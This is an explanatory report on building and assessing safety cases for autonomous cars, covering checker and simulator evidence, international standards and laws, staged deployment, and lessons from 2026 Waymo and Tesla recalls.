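Injected faults can be easier to catch than natural ones, so testers also need to try the checker on the driving model's real failures. They could collect 200 simulated runs in which the model crashed without a checker, and repeat them with the checker on. If the checker fails to prevent 10 of these crashes, its miss rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 9%. Multiplying the two systems' separate failure rates would greatly understate how often both fail if they tend to fail in the same scenes. Testers also need to count needless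 interventions on ordinary drives and record how hard the car braked each time.

A good checker can also hide the fact that the driving model is getting worse. In *SafetyNet*, the fallback layer kept collisions close to zero however mature the planner was. Developers therefore need to record every intervention and also test the driving model without the checker. A new version that needs the checker twice as often depends more on a single safeguard against crashes, even if the number of collisions hasn't changed.

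## Writing the safety case and meeting the law

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It helps people decide whether thousands of test results for the driving model, simulator and fallback justify putting the car on the road. California now requires a safety case before a driverless car may go into service, and the new UN rules on automated driving also rely on safety cases.

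### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops for stationary vehicles on real roads". Evidence is a result, such as 3,000 simulated runs in which the car stopped every time. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, and it is the easiest part to leave out because the connection often seems obvious.

The argument in this example assumes that the simulated brakes work like the real ones, that the 3,000 vehicles resemble those on real streets, and that the developer will release the same software it tested. Each assumption becomes a claim that needs its own evidence, and this continues until every claim rests on a test or a measurement.

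A reviewer can challenge a safety case by looking for reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence is correct. Safety engineers call these defeaters. For example, a driving model may do well in simulated tests because it trained in the same simulator and learned to exploit its flaws. A good safety case lists the known defeaters and identifies those that remain unanswered.

### A short safety case for stationary vehicles

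The safety case for the robotaxi from the hazard analysis might claim that "the car avoids stationary vehicles within its declared conditions", which are city roads at up to 50 km/h in dry or wet weather. No car avoids every collision, so the claim needs a limit, such as one collision with a stationary vehicle per million miles. The argument is that the driving model rarely fails, the independent checker catches most of its failures, and the tests are reliable evidence of both. All the figures are illustrative.

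| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives itself only in declared conditions | Track tests in which the conditions change during the drive | Ice may form where the sensors can't detect it |
| The model reacts to the vehicle itself | Matched runs with and without the vehicle, at all declared speeds | The tests may lack unusual vehicles, such as an overturned trailer |
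| It reacts in time | Closed-loop runs on the car's own computer, without pauses | A rare delay may be longer than any in the tests |
| The simulator is accurate enough | The same stops on a track, with several driving models | The track has few kinds of street and road surface |
| The model rarely fails | 3,000 new random encounters in simulation with the checker off, and no collisions | Future traffic may differ from the traffic that supplied the encounters |
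| The checker catches most failures | 200 simulated crashes repeated with the checker on, of which it prevented 190 | These crashes may be easier to catch than natural ones |
| The results apply to the released version | Matching software and hardware records | The cars in service may age or have badly aligned cameras |

By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a collision support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the car meets a stationary vehicle in its lane once every 100 miles, that rate still allows 10 collisions per million miles, ten times the limit. The checker missed 10 of 200 crashes, so its miss rate is probably no higher than 9%. Multiplying 10 collisions by 9% gives 0.9 per million miles, just inside the limit.

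The whole case therefore depends on the checker, which is open to serious doubt. If the team found those 200 crashes by searching for dangerous situations, the checker may miss a larger share of crashes in ordinary ones. A true miss rate of 20% would allow two collisions per million miles. The combined result is also less certain than either limit alone, because both have to hold.

The team could instead simulate 30,000 encounters. If the car had no collisions, this would meet the limit without relying on the checker. But the case would then depend on the simulator being accurate about events that happen once in 10,000 encounters, and a few dozen stops on a track can't show that. Writing the case down makes this trade-off visible, which is a good reason to start before the tests are finished.

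### What the standards ask for

Four standards cover much of this work, and they ask for different things.

| Standard | What it asks for | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, third edition (2023) | A safety case for the whole autonomous product, with independent assessment | It sets no pass mark for driving and no minimum mileage |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety requirements for AI components, control of their data, and an argument that the remaining errors are acceptable | It doesn't go into the details of particular AI methods |
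| ISO 34502 (2022) | Test scenarios derived systematically from what can go wrong in perception, traffic and vehicle control | It applies to limited-access highways |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Steps for designing, verifying and validating a complete automated driving system | It offers guidance and focuses on Levels 3 and 4 |

(A Level 3 car drives itself but may ask a person to take over. A Level 4 car needs no such person within its declared domain.)

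The standards fit together fairly well. A developer could use UL 4600 for the overall case, ISO/TS 5083 for the development process and ISO/PAS 8800 for the driving model. ISO 34502 would help with scenarios, although the robotaxi in the example drives on city streets, which that standard doesn't cover.

None of the four is written specifically for foundation models or learned simulators. ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest, because a vision-language-action model installed in a car is an AI component. But its scope excludes specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, and a learned simulator running in a data centre is such a tool. The five levels that Oefinger and colleagues proposed would help fill this gap, but they have no official status.

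The UN's vehicle forum has not filled this gap either. Its AI working group is still drafting a reference document and plans to submit it in June 2027, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

### How the law stands in December 2026

| | Who judges safety | Approval before deployment? | Evidence from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | A national approval authority | Yes | The tools must meet credibility criteria |
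| European Union | A national approval authority | Yes | The simulator must match reality closely enough for its declared use, and can't be the only evidence |
| United Kingdom | The transport secretary | Yes, once the full scheme starts | The 2024 Act itself sets no standard |
| United States, federal | The manufacturer | No | No specific requirement |
| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Yes | It can support the safety case for a permit change, but road miles are still compulsory |
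| China | The industry ministry | Yes | A mandatory standard with set test scenarios was awaiting approval in June |

The UN has produced two texts with the same technical requirements but different legal effects. One is Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Twelve parties, including the United States, China, the EU, Britain and Japan, voted for it on 24 June 2026 (session report in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). It doesn't bind carmakers directly, because each country has to put it into its own law.

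The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, provides for approvals that participating countries recognise. It is not in force, although news reports in June called it adopted. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the parties to its 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations in a treaty notice dated 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of those parties object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. This fits the date of January 2027 in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), but not the wait of about a month expected in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

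Under the new rules, manufacturers need an audited safety management system, and the car must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules rely more on that system, the safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026).

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of its approval scheme isn't running yet. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, the transport secretary authorises vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and has to publish safety principles. These must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

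That comparison is stricter than the EU's. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. A car could be slightly safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. California also forbids "unreasonable risk" but leaves the term undefined, as Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) points out.

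China's industry ministry approves vehicle models before they go on sale. It approved the first two Level 3 cars in December 2025, for limited stretches of road. The ministry is preparing a mandatory national standard for Levels 3 and 4 that will be more detailed than the UN text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The drafting was reportedly complete by late June, and the standard was going through approval (王, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, 2026).

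### What the EU demands of a simulator

The EU regulation has the most detailed rules on simulation among the legal texts discussed here. It covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs, and in automated parking. Approval can draw on simulation, track tests and road tests, but it "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must also carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests.

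Several of these tests closely match the stationary-vehicle hazard. The car must avoid a stationary car, motorcycle or pedestrian at speeds up to its maximum. It must also cope with an obstacle that appears when the vehicle ahead swerves around it. Another test checks for needless braking. The car may not demand braking of more than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole cover.

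If the manufacturer also wants to use simulation results, it has to show that the simulator is credible.

1. It states what the simulator is for, what it assumes and where its limits are. The assessment then defines the range within which the simulator counts as evidence.
2. It checks the code for errors, estimates the numerical error, and finds out which inputs affect the results most.
3. It compares simulated and real behaviour, for example speeds, positions and the moment when the brakes come on. The manufacturer sets the required accuracy and has to justify it.
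4. It works out how uncertain the results are and adds a safety margin. For example, if simulated stopping distances could be wrong by 1.5 metres, a car that stops 2 metres short in simulation has shown a gap of only half a metre.
5. It keeps every version that produced data for the approval and describes the whole process in a "simulation handbook". The authority assesses this and may run physical tests of its own.

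These rules apply to any simulator, including a learned one, but the second step suits conventional simulators much better. The regulation describes it as checking that the software correctly implements its mathematical models. A video world model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, so a lorry can vanish from the video even when the code has no errors. The manufacturer must also give ranges for critical parameters it can't determine exactly, which makes sense for tyre grip but hardly for a single weight in a neural network.

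Simulators that use randomness must be able to repeat a run exactly. This is easier than it looks, because developers can usually save the random numbers and control the hardware settings. Comparison with reality works the same way for learned and conventional simulators, so most of the evidence for a learned simulator's credibility has to come from that comparison.

The regulation sets no minimum correlation or maximum error. This is sensible, because a simulator for parking needs a different accuracy from one for motorway merging. However, the authority then has to notice if a manufacturer reports a high correlation but says little about how far the simulated failure rate is from the real one.

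The EU's small-series scheme also limits registrations of these cars to 1,500 per vehicle type each year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The regulation adds technical requirements for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h, as a step towards lifting the cap for that use first.

### Self-certification or prior approval

In the United States, a carmaker must certify that a vehicle meets federal safety standards, or get an exemption, before selling it for road use, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. The government doesn't approve the design first. Federal standards define tests for brakes and lights, but none yet measures how well an automated system drives.

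For nearly a decade, the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. Covington notes that these tend to be high-level and that NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them.

This may change, as the Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rulemaking in which NHTSA would ask for comments on how to assess automated driving. The agency expects eventually to require objective, repeatable tests. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported that the Trump administration was working on requirements for how automated cars behave on the road. The government is also loosening older rules. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a proposal to let highly automated cars be built without a brake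 pedal.

The best argument for self-certification is that delay can lead to deaths. A one-year approval delay for a service as large and as safe as Waymo's was in June 2026 would have led to about 640 more injury crashes, assuming people had driven those miles themselves. A carmaker also knows its system better than any official does, faces lawsuits and recalls if the system is unsafe, and can release a safety fix without waiting for permission.

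On the other side, nobody knew how safe Waymo's cars were before they had driven millions of miles, and the next company's system may be much worse. Lawsuits and recalls usually come after a failure, and the person hit may be a pedestrian who never agreed to take part. Prior approval also lets an authority demand a change while it is still easy to make. Vimal (2026), in *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*, reports that Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject Tesla's supervised system unless the company removed its ability to exceed speed limits. (That system needs an attentive driver, so it falls under different rules from a robotaxi.)

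The argument for prior approval is stronger for a first driverless release, which has no record on the road, than for frequent small updates to a system with a long record. For those updates, a slow authority could delay the repair of a known fault.

California already requires approval despite the federal approach. Its DMV finalised new rules on 28 April 2026. Companies must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives a minimum of 50,000 miles for cars in each test phase. Robotaxi companies must separately satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission.

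The 50,000-mile minimum is too short to show that a system is as safe as a human driver. By the rule of three, completing it without an injury crash shows only that the injury crash rate is probably below 60 per million miles, which is about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's cities. The minimum can reveal a terrible driver, but the decision has to rest mostly on the safety case.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to cover AI safety as a separate subject, along with functional safety, the safety of the intended function, cybersecurity and operations. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review it. For certain changes to an existing permit, the company must update the case with data from road tests or virtual simulation. A car maker normally must also drive another 25,000 test miles for these changes.

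### Prescribed tests or safety cases

A prescribed test treats every company the same. A car that hits a stationary dummy on the track fails, whatever the company argues. A test like the EU's might well have exposed the fault in Alpamayo-1.5, which described stopped vehicles in fluent text and then drove into them. Officials also need much less expertise to witness a test than to find the weak point in a thousand-page argument.

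A developer can train its model on a published test. The EU reduces this risk by having the authority choose the combinations of speed, target position and road curvature. But even a few hundred track tests cover a tiny part of city driving, and a foundation model can fail in ways the test designers didn't anticipate.

A safety case can cover the whole declared domain, including hazards specific to one design. If a car relies on a learned simulator or a separate checker, the developer has to justify that reliance, whereas a fixed list of tests might not cover it. Safety cases are also easier to adapt to new technology, because the authority doesn't have to rewrite its rules for every new kind of model.

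Safety cases and minimum tests work best together. The tests catch basic failures that a skilled writer might explain away, and the safety case has to deal with everything the tests leave out. The EU already combines them by requiring manufacturers to document their safety concept and validation as well as pass the minimum tests. China is taking a similar approach by adding standard scenarios to the UN framework.

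### When a persuasive case is wrong

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that a developer can write a convincing one for an unsafe system. The writers set out to show that the system is safe, so they tend to look for supporting evidence and stop once they have enough. They also choose the scenarios, the simulator and the statistics, so a long safety case full of graphs can increase people's confidence in the car without making it safer.

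In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the danger and that the work on it was full of errors. Most of the people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. A robotaxi team whose cars have driven millions of miles could easily make the same mistake about a retrained model.

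Supporters of safety cases reply that someone independent has to assess them. UL 4600 requires this, and California and the EU give the job to a public authority. An outsider has less reason to want the case to succeed, and may question assumptions that the developer's engineers no longer notice.

The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, a company that the review criticised for failing to do its job properly, so appointing an independent assessor is not enough. An assessor who sees only the finished document can check whether the argument is consistent, but not whether the developer left out the worst results. A developer that pays its assessor and can replace it the next year also has some influence over the verdict.

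To assess a foundation model, an assessor needs access to the model and the simulator, the complete list of failed and discarded runs, and enough computing power to repeat some of them. The assessor should also test the car on scenarios the developer has never seen and try to build a case that the car is unsafe. In the stationary-vehicle example, this could mean collecting 200 new failures in ordinary traffic and counting how many the checker misses. If it misses 40, the evidence no longer supports the original claim.

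The law can also deter deliberate deception. Britain's 2024 Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information about a self-driving vehicle, or to give false or misleading safety information about one. The penalties are heavier if this leads to death or serious injury. But this offence does little about a team that honestly believes its own flawed safety case.

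## Releasing in stages and learning from failures on the road

Even an honest team and a careful assessor can approve a flawed safety case, and the flaw may show up only once the car is in traffic. Developers can limit the harm by releasing the car in stages, so that few people are exposed to a fault before someone notices it.

### Five stages

First, a person drives while the system receives live sensor data and plans a path without controlling the car. Although this test is open-loop, testers can still use it to check whether the system recognises a stopped lorry in real rain and how long it takes on the car's own computer. They can also measure how often people step out from between parked cars, which they need for importance sampling.

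The conditions in this table are illustrative.

| Stage | New evidence | Condition for moving on | Trigger for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running beside a human driver | What the system detects and plans on real streets | Engineers have explained every plan that would have hit something | A new sensor or model makes the old recordings unrepresentative |
| Supervised driving | How the car behaves when its own actions count | The estimated crash rate without the supervisor is below the limit | A dangerous takeover that nobody can explain |
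| Driverless, no passengers | Whether the fallback and remote help work when nobody can grab the wheel | A set mileage without a serious failure, and every forced stop ended somewhere safe | A crash the software caused, or a fallback that failed |
| Limited service | Pick-ups, drop-offs and failures too rare to appear earlier | Enough miles to compare injury crashes with human drivers | The same dangerous behaviour twice, even without a crash |
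| Expansion | Whether the results hold in new places and with more cars | Each new place passes the earlier stages | A higher failure rate than in the old area |

Testing without passengers still puts pedestrians at risk, so driverless testing should start on slow, quiet streets. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that California requires heavy vehicles to complete at least 500,000 miles in each testing phase, ten times the requirement for cars.

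Companies expand step by step. Tesla started its commercial Cybercab service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of cars and plans to gradually add more, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo uses closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. When a company adds a new city, road type or vehicle, it should repeat the early stages for whatever is new.

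### What a safety driver hides

Suppose a car makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles, and each error would injure someone if nobody stepped in. If a safety driver catches 99 out of 100 errors, the test fleet has one injury crash per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in Waymo's cities. Without the safety driver, the car would have 100 injury crashes per million miles, about 27 times the human rate, even though the test results make it look almost four times as safe as people. Over California's minimum of 50,000 supervised miles, the car would probably have no crashes and about five takeovers.

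Engineers therefore have to count takeovers, but this measure is imperfect too. Nervous drivers take over when the car would have been fine, and drivers take over less often as they come to trust the car. A falling takeover rate can mean that the car has improved or that drivers are paying less attention.

After a safety driver takes over, the recording shows what the driver did but not what the software would have done. The team therefore has to restart each case in a simulator from a few seconds before the takeover and let the software keep driving. If two of five takeovers in 50,000 miles end in a simulated crash, the estimate is 40 crashes per million miles, before accounting for the simulator's errors. The team should also review random stretches without a takeover, since a driver can overlook an error that happened to cause no harm.

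### Updating a large fleet

Suppose an update introduces a dangerous error that occurs once every 50,000 miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in June, would make this error about 11 times a day. If only 2% of the cars get the update, the error would appear about once every four days.

If engineers need a day after the first error to notice it and withdraw the update, the full fleet makes about 11 more errors in that time, while the small group has about a one-in-five chance of making any more. But the error takes longer to show up in the small group, which may never encounter a rare condition such as a flood.

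### May 2026: floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026), and nobody was hurt.

Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes a defect that may cause the car, on faster roads, to slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. None had to visit a garage, because Waymo owns them all and applied the interim remedy itself.

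For that remedy, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes on the day of the event to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It was still developing the final repair when it filed the report on 6 May. In San Antonio, it suspended service for weeks, then returned to an earlier stage of release by sending the cars out without passengers.

A restriction like this works only if the company can predict the hazard, so it would do little about a burst water main on a dry day.

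The event looks a little like the fault in Alpamayo-1.5, since the car detected the hazard but didn't respond strongly enough. But Waymo didn't explain in its filing why the software drove on. The software may have estimated that the water was shallow enough to cross slowly, which would be a different fault from ignoring it.

### Whether simulation failed

In February, two months before the flood, Waymo demonstrated its world model with a simulated cul-de-sac under water. This shows that the simulator could generate a flooded street, but not whether Waymo tested its driving software on a flooded 40 mph road, or what happened if it did. We therefore can't conclude from the demonstration that Waymo had practised for floods in simulation and that the practice didn't work.

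Several explanations fit the public facts, and different internal records would support each one.

| Possible explanation | Record that would support it |
|---|---|
| Waymo never tested a flooded fast road | A list of tests from before 20 April without this scenario |
| The software failed the test and Waymo released it anyway | The failed run, and the decision to accept the risk |
| The test accepted slowing down as a pass | A passed run in which the car drives into the water |
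| The simulated flood was unrealistic | The same software stops in the simulation but continues when it receives the real sensor recording |
| A later update introduced the fault | An older version stops in the same test |

Of these explanations, only an unrealistic simulated flood would be a fault in the simulator. The others concern the choice of tests, the pass criterion or the release decision. The recall filing doesn't mention simulation or include any of these records, so an outside assessor would have to ask Waymo for them.

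### June 2026: closed freeway lanes

Waymo's next recall covered 3,871 cars that could operate on freeways without a driver. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them.

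Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided on a recall.

Waymo said the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, and that both could happen together. The update addressed both problems, made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, improved their response to emergency vehicles there, and gave remote staff more ways to help. Waymo began the update on 16 June and started to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

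The 13 events fell on only three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same site, so these events are closer to three independent failures than to 13. The rule of three assumes independent trials, but a thousand cars passing the same set of cones are not independent, so their safe passage is weak evidence about the next set. Because the mistakes tend to repeat, a warning sent to the whole fleet after the first car's mistake could prevent several of the others, if it arrives in time.

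### Repairs that didn't end the problem

The freeway problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. One car also tried to get past police who were slowing traffic on a freeway. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo had no final repair at the end of November.

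These incidents show that the June repair didn't eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. Outsiders can't tell whether it did without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly.

On the same day, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars respond to police and emergency workers directing traffic by hand. In the collision that prompted it, the car followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed that repair on 6 November. A good test would hide the officer for one second, then three, then ten, and check that the car doesn't go just because it can no longer see the officer.

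An older repair is also in doubt. In September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo detected the event through its monitoring. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the affected software began with a release on 20 August 2025, which suggests that an update had introduced the fault. Waymo said its repair was fully in place on 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after that date.

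This is worrying, but "most" is a weak measure of whether the repair worked, because the period after it was about four times as long as the period between the August release and the repair. With equally heavy traffic in both periods, a repair that halved the rate would still leave two thirds of the incidents after it. Halving the rate isn't good enough, though, when the failure is illegally passing a school bus.

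### Tesla in fog and glare

Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving (FSD) comes closer to a single network and relies only on cameras. NHTSA began investigating it in October 2024 after crashes in fog, glare and similar conditions. By the time the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, it had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

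The agency found that a system meant to detect poor camera visibility had failed to recognise common conditions in these crashes. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that in several of them, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis indicated that an update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA was still requesting information from Tesla in July 2026, so the investigation hadn't yet established a defect. It also hadn't shown that end-to-end design caused the crashes. Tesla finished its switch to a fully end-to-end network only in September 2024, so the earliest crashes may have involved older software. A conventional system with the same cameras might also have missed the vehicles.

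Crash statistics also miss failures that a supervising driver corrects, such as when the driver notices fog and brakes in time. The cause of a failure can be harder to find in an end-to-end network, which may have no separate list of detected vehicles for investigators to inspect.

### Turning a road failure into a test

Suppose a car has driven between cones into a closed lane. The team could proceed as follows.

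1. **Reconstruct it.** Engineers save the sensor data and software version, rebuild the scene and run the same software in it. The car should make the same mistake. If it doesn't, the reconstruction is probably missing whatever caused the failure, and a repair that passes there proves little.

2. **Vary it.** Five speeds, four cone spacings, three kinds of light and four patterns of traffic give 240 versions. The team should set some aside for the final test. It also needs matched scenes in which the cones stand beside an open lane and the car should continue.

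3. **Find the cause.** Cars can enter the same lane for different reasons, as the Chinese technology column 具身研习社 (2026), in *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？*, points out. Engineers can tell the planner directly that the lane is closed. If the car now stays out, recognition was at fault. If it still enters, they can remove the other hazards one by one to see which the planner was avoiding.

4. **Retest the whole system.** The column cites researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan, who describe a "seesaw effect" in which training makes a model safer in some situations and less safe in others. A car that has learned to avoid cones might brake for every cone beside the road. The new version therefore has to pass the saved variations, the old regression tests, new ordinary traffic and the tests for delay and needless braking.

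5. **Release it in stages again.** Before the release, the team writes down how many failures would show that the repair hasn't worked. Otherwise it's easy to explain away each new one as a special case.

Software can do much of the reconstruction and variation. World Engine, which the column describes, finds dangerous moments in driving logs, rebuilds them and generates similar scenes. But Hu and colleagues found that its traffic reacts too strongly, so a fix for merging near cones could pass in simulation just because the other cars made room.

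### Who checks the critic

No group of people could watch every mile a large fleet drives. Waymo uses an AI critic to look for bad driving in millions of road miles a week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo presents the critic as protection against a driver "grading its own homework". It checks safety, compliance with traffic law and comfort, and leaves the most complex cases to engineers.

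That protection is only partial because the critic and the driver share a foundation model, so both could fail to recognise a row of cones as a closure.

Comparing the critic's flags with outside reports gives an estimate of how many cases it misses. Suppose the critic flags 40 closed-lane entries in a month, road crews, police and passengers report 20, and 10 are on both lists. The critic caught half of the cases that outsiders reported. If it catches half of all cases, the true total is 40 × 20 / 10 = 80, and 30 are on neither list. This assumes that the two lists are independent. Both probably favour obvious cases, so the real total is likely to be higher.

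The company can also have people review a random sample of drives that the critic approved. Outside reviewers would be better, because they have no reason to want few faults found.

### What to publish

Crash statistics alone would have hidden the freeway problem, since Waymo reported no collisions in the autumn incidents. A useful public record would include:

- miles driven by software version, road type and release stage
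- crashes, and dangerous events without a crash, such as entering a closed lane or passing a stopped school bus
- how often the cars met each hazard, so that readers can calculate a rate
- the cause of each serious failure, the repair, and any repeats after the repair
- every restriction on where the cars may drive, with the dates and the reason
- how many known failures the automated critic missed

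*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) questions how much the public can learn from redacted federal crash records. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, such as passengers' identities, but they can remove names and exact addresses without removing the software version or the description of what the car did.

### When to suspend service

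A company should choose its triggers for a response before an incident, while nobody is under pressure to keep the cars running. It can match the response to the size of the problem.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One car enters a closed lane | Block that site for the whole fleet within minutes |
| Several cars make the same dangerous error, or the cause is unknown | Stop driving everywhere on that type of road or in that weather |
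| The error returns after a repair | Keep the restriction until someone outside the company has checked the new evidence |
| The software may have caused a serious injury | Stop that version wherever the same thing could happen |
| The fallback or the monitoring stops working across the fleet | Stop all driverless service |

Authorities can also act if the company doesn't. California's emergency officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The robotaxi company Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly.

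Suspending service has the same drawback as delaying approval, because people drive themselves instead. At Waymo's mileage and crash rates in June, a complete halt would lead to about 12 more injury crashes a week, which is a good reason to suspend only the dangerous part of the service. This estimate is a weak argument against the freeway halt, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets.

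The DMV's freeway restriction will stay until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need them to pass about 3,000 separate work sites without entering any. The order also covers testing, so Waymo can't collect this evidence with autonomous cars on California's freeways. It could collect some of it by running the software in the background while a person drives, since even an open-loop test shows whether the planned path goes between the cones.
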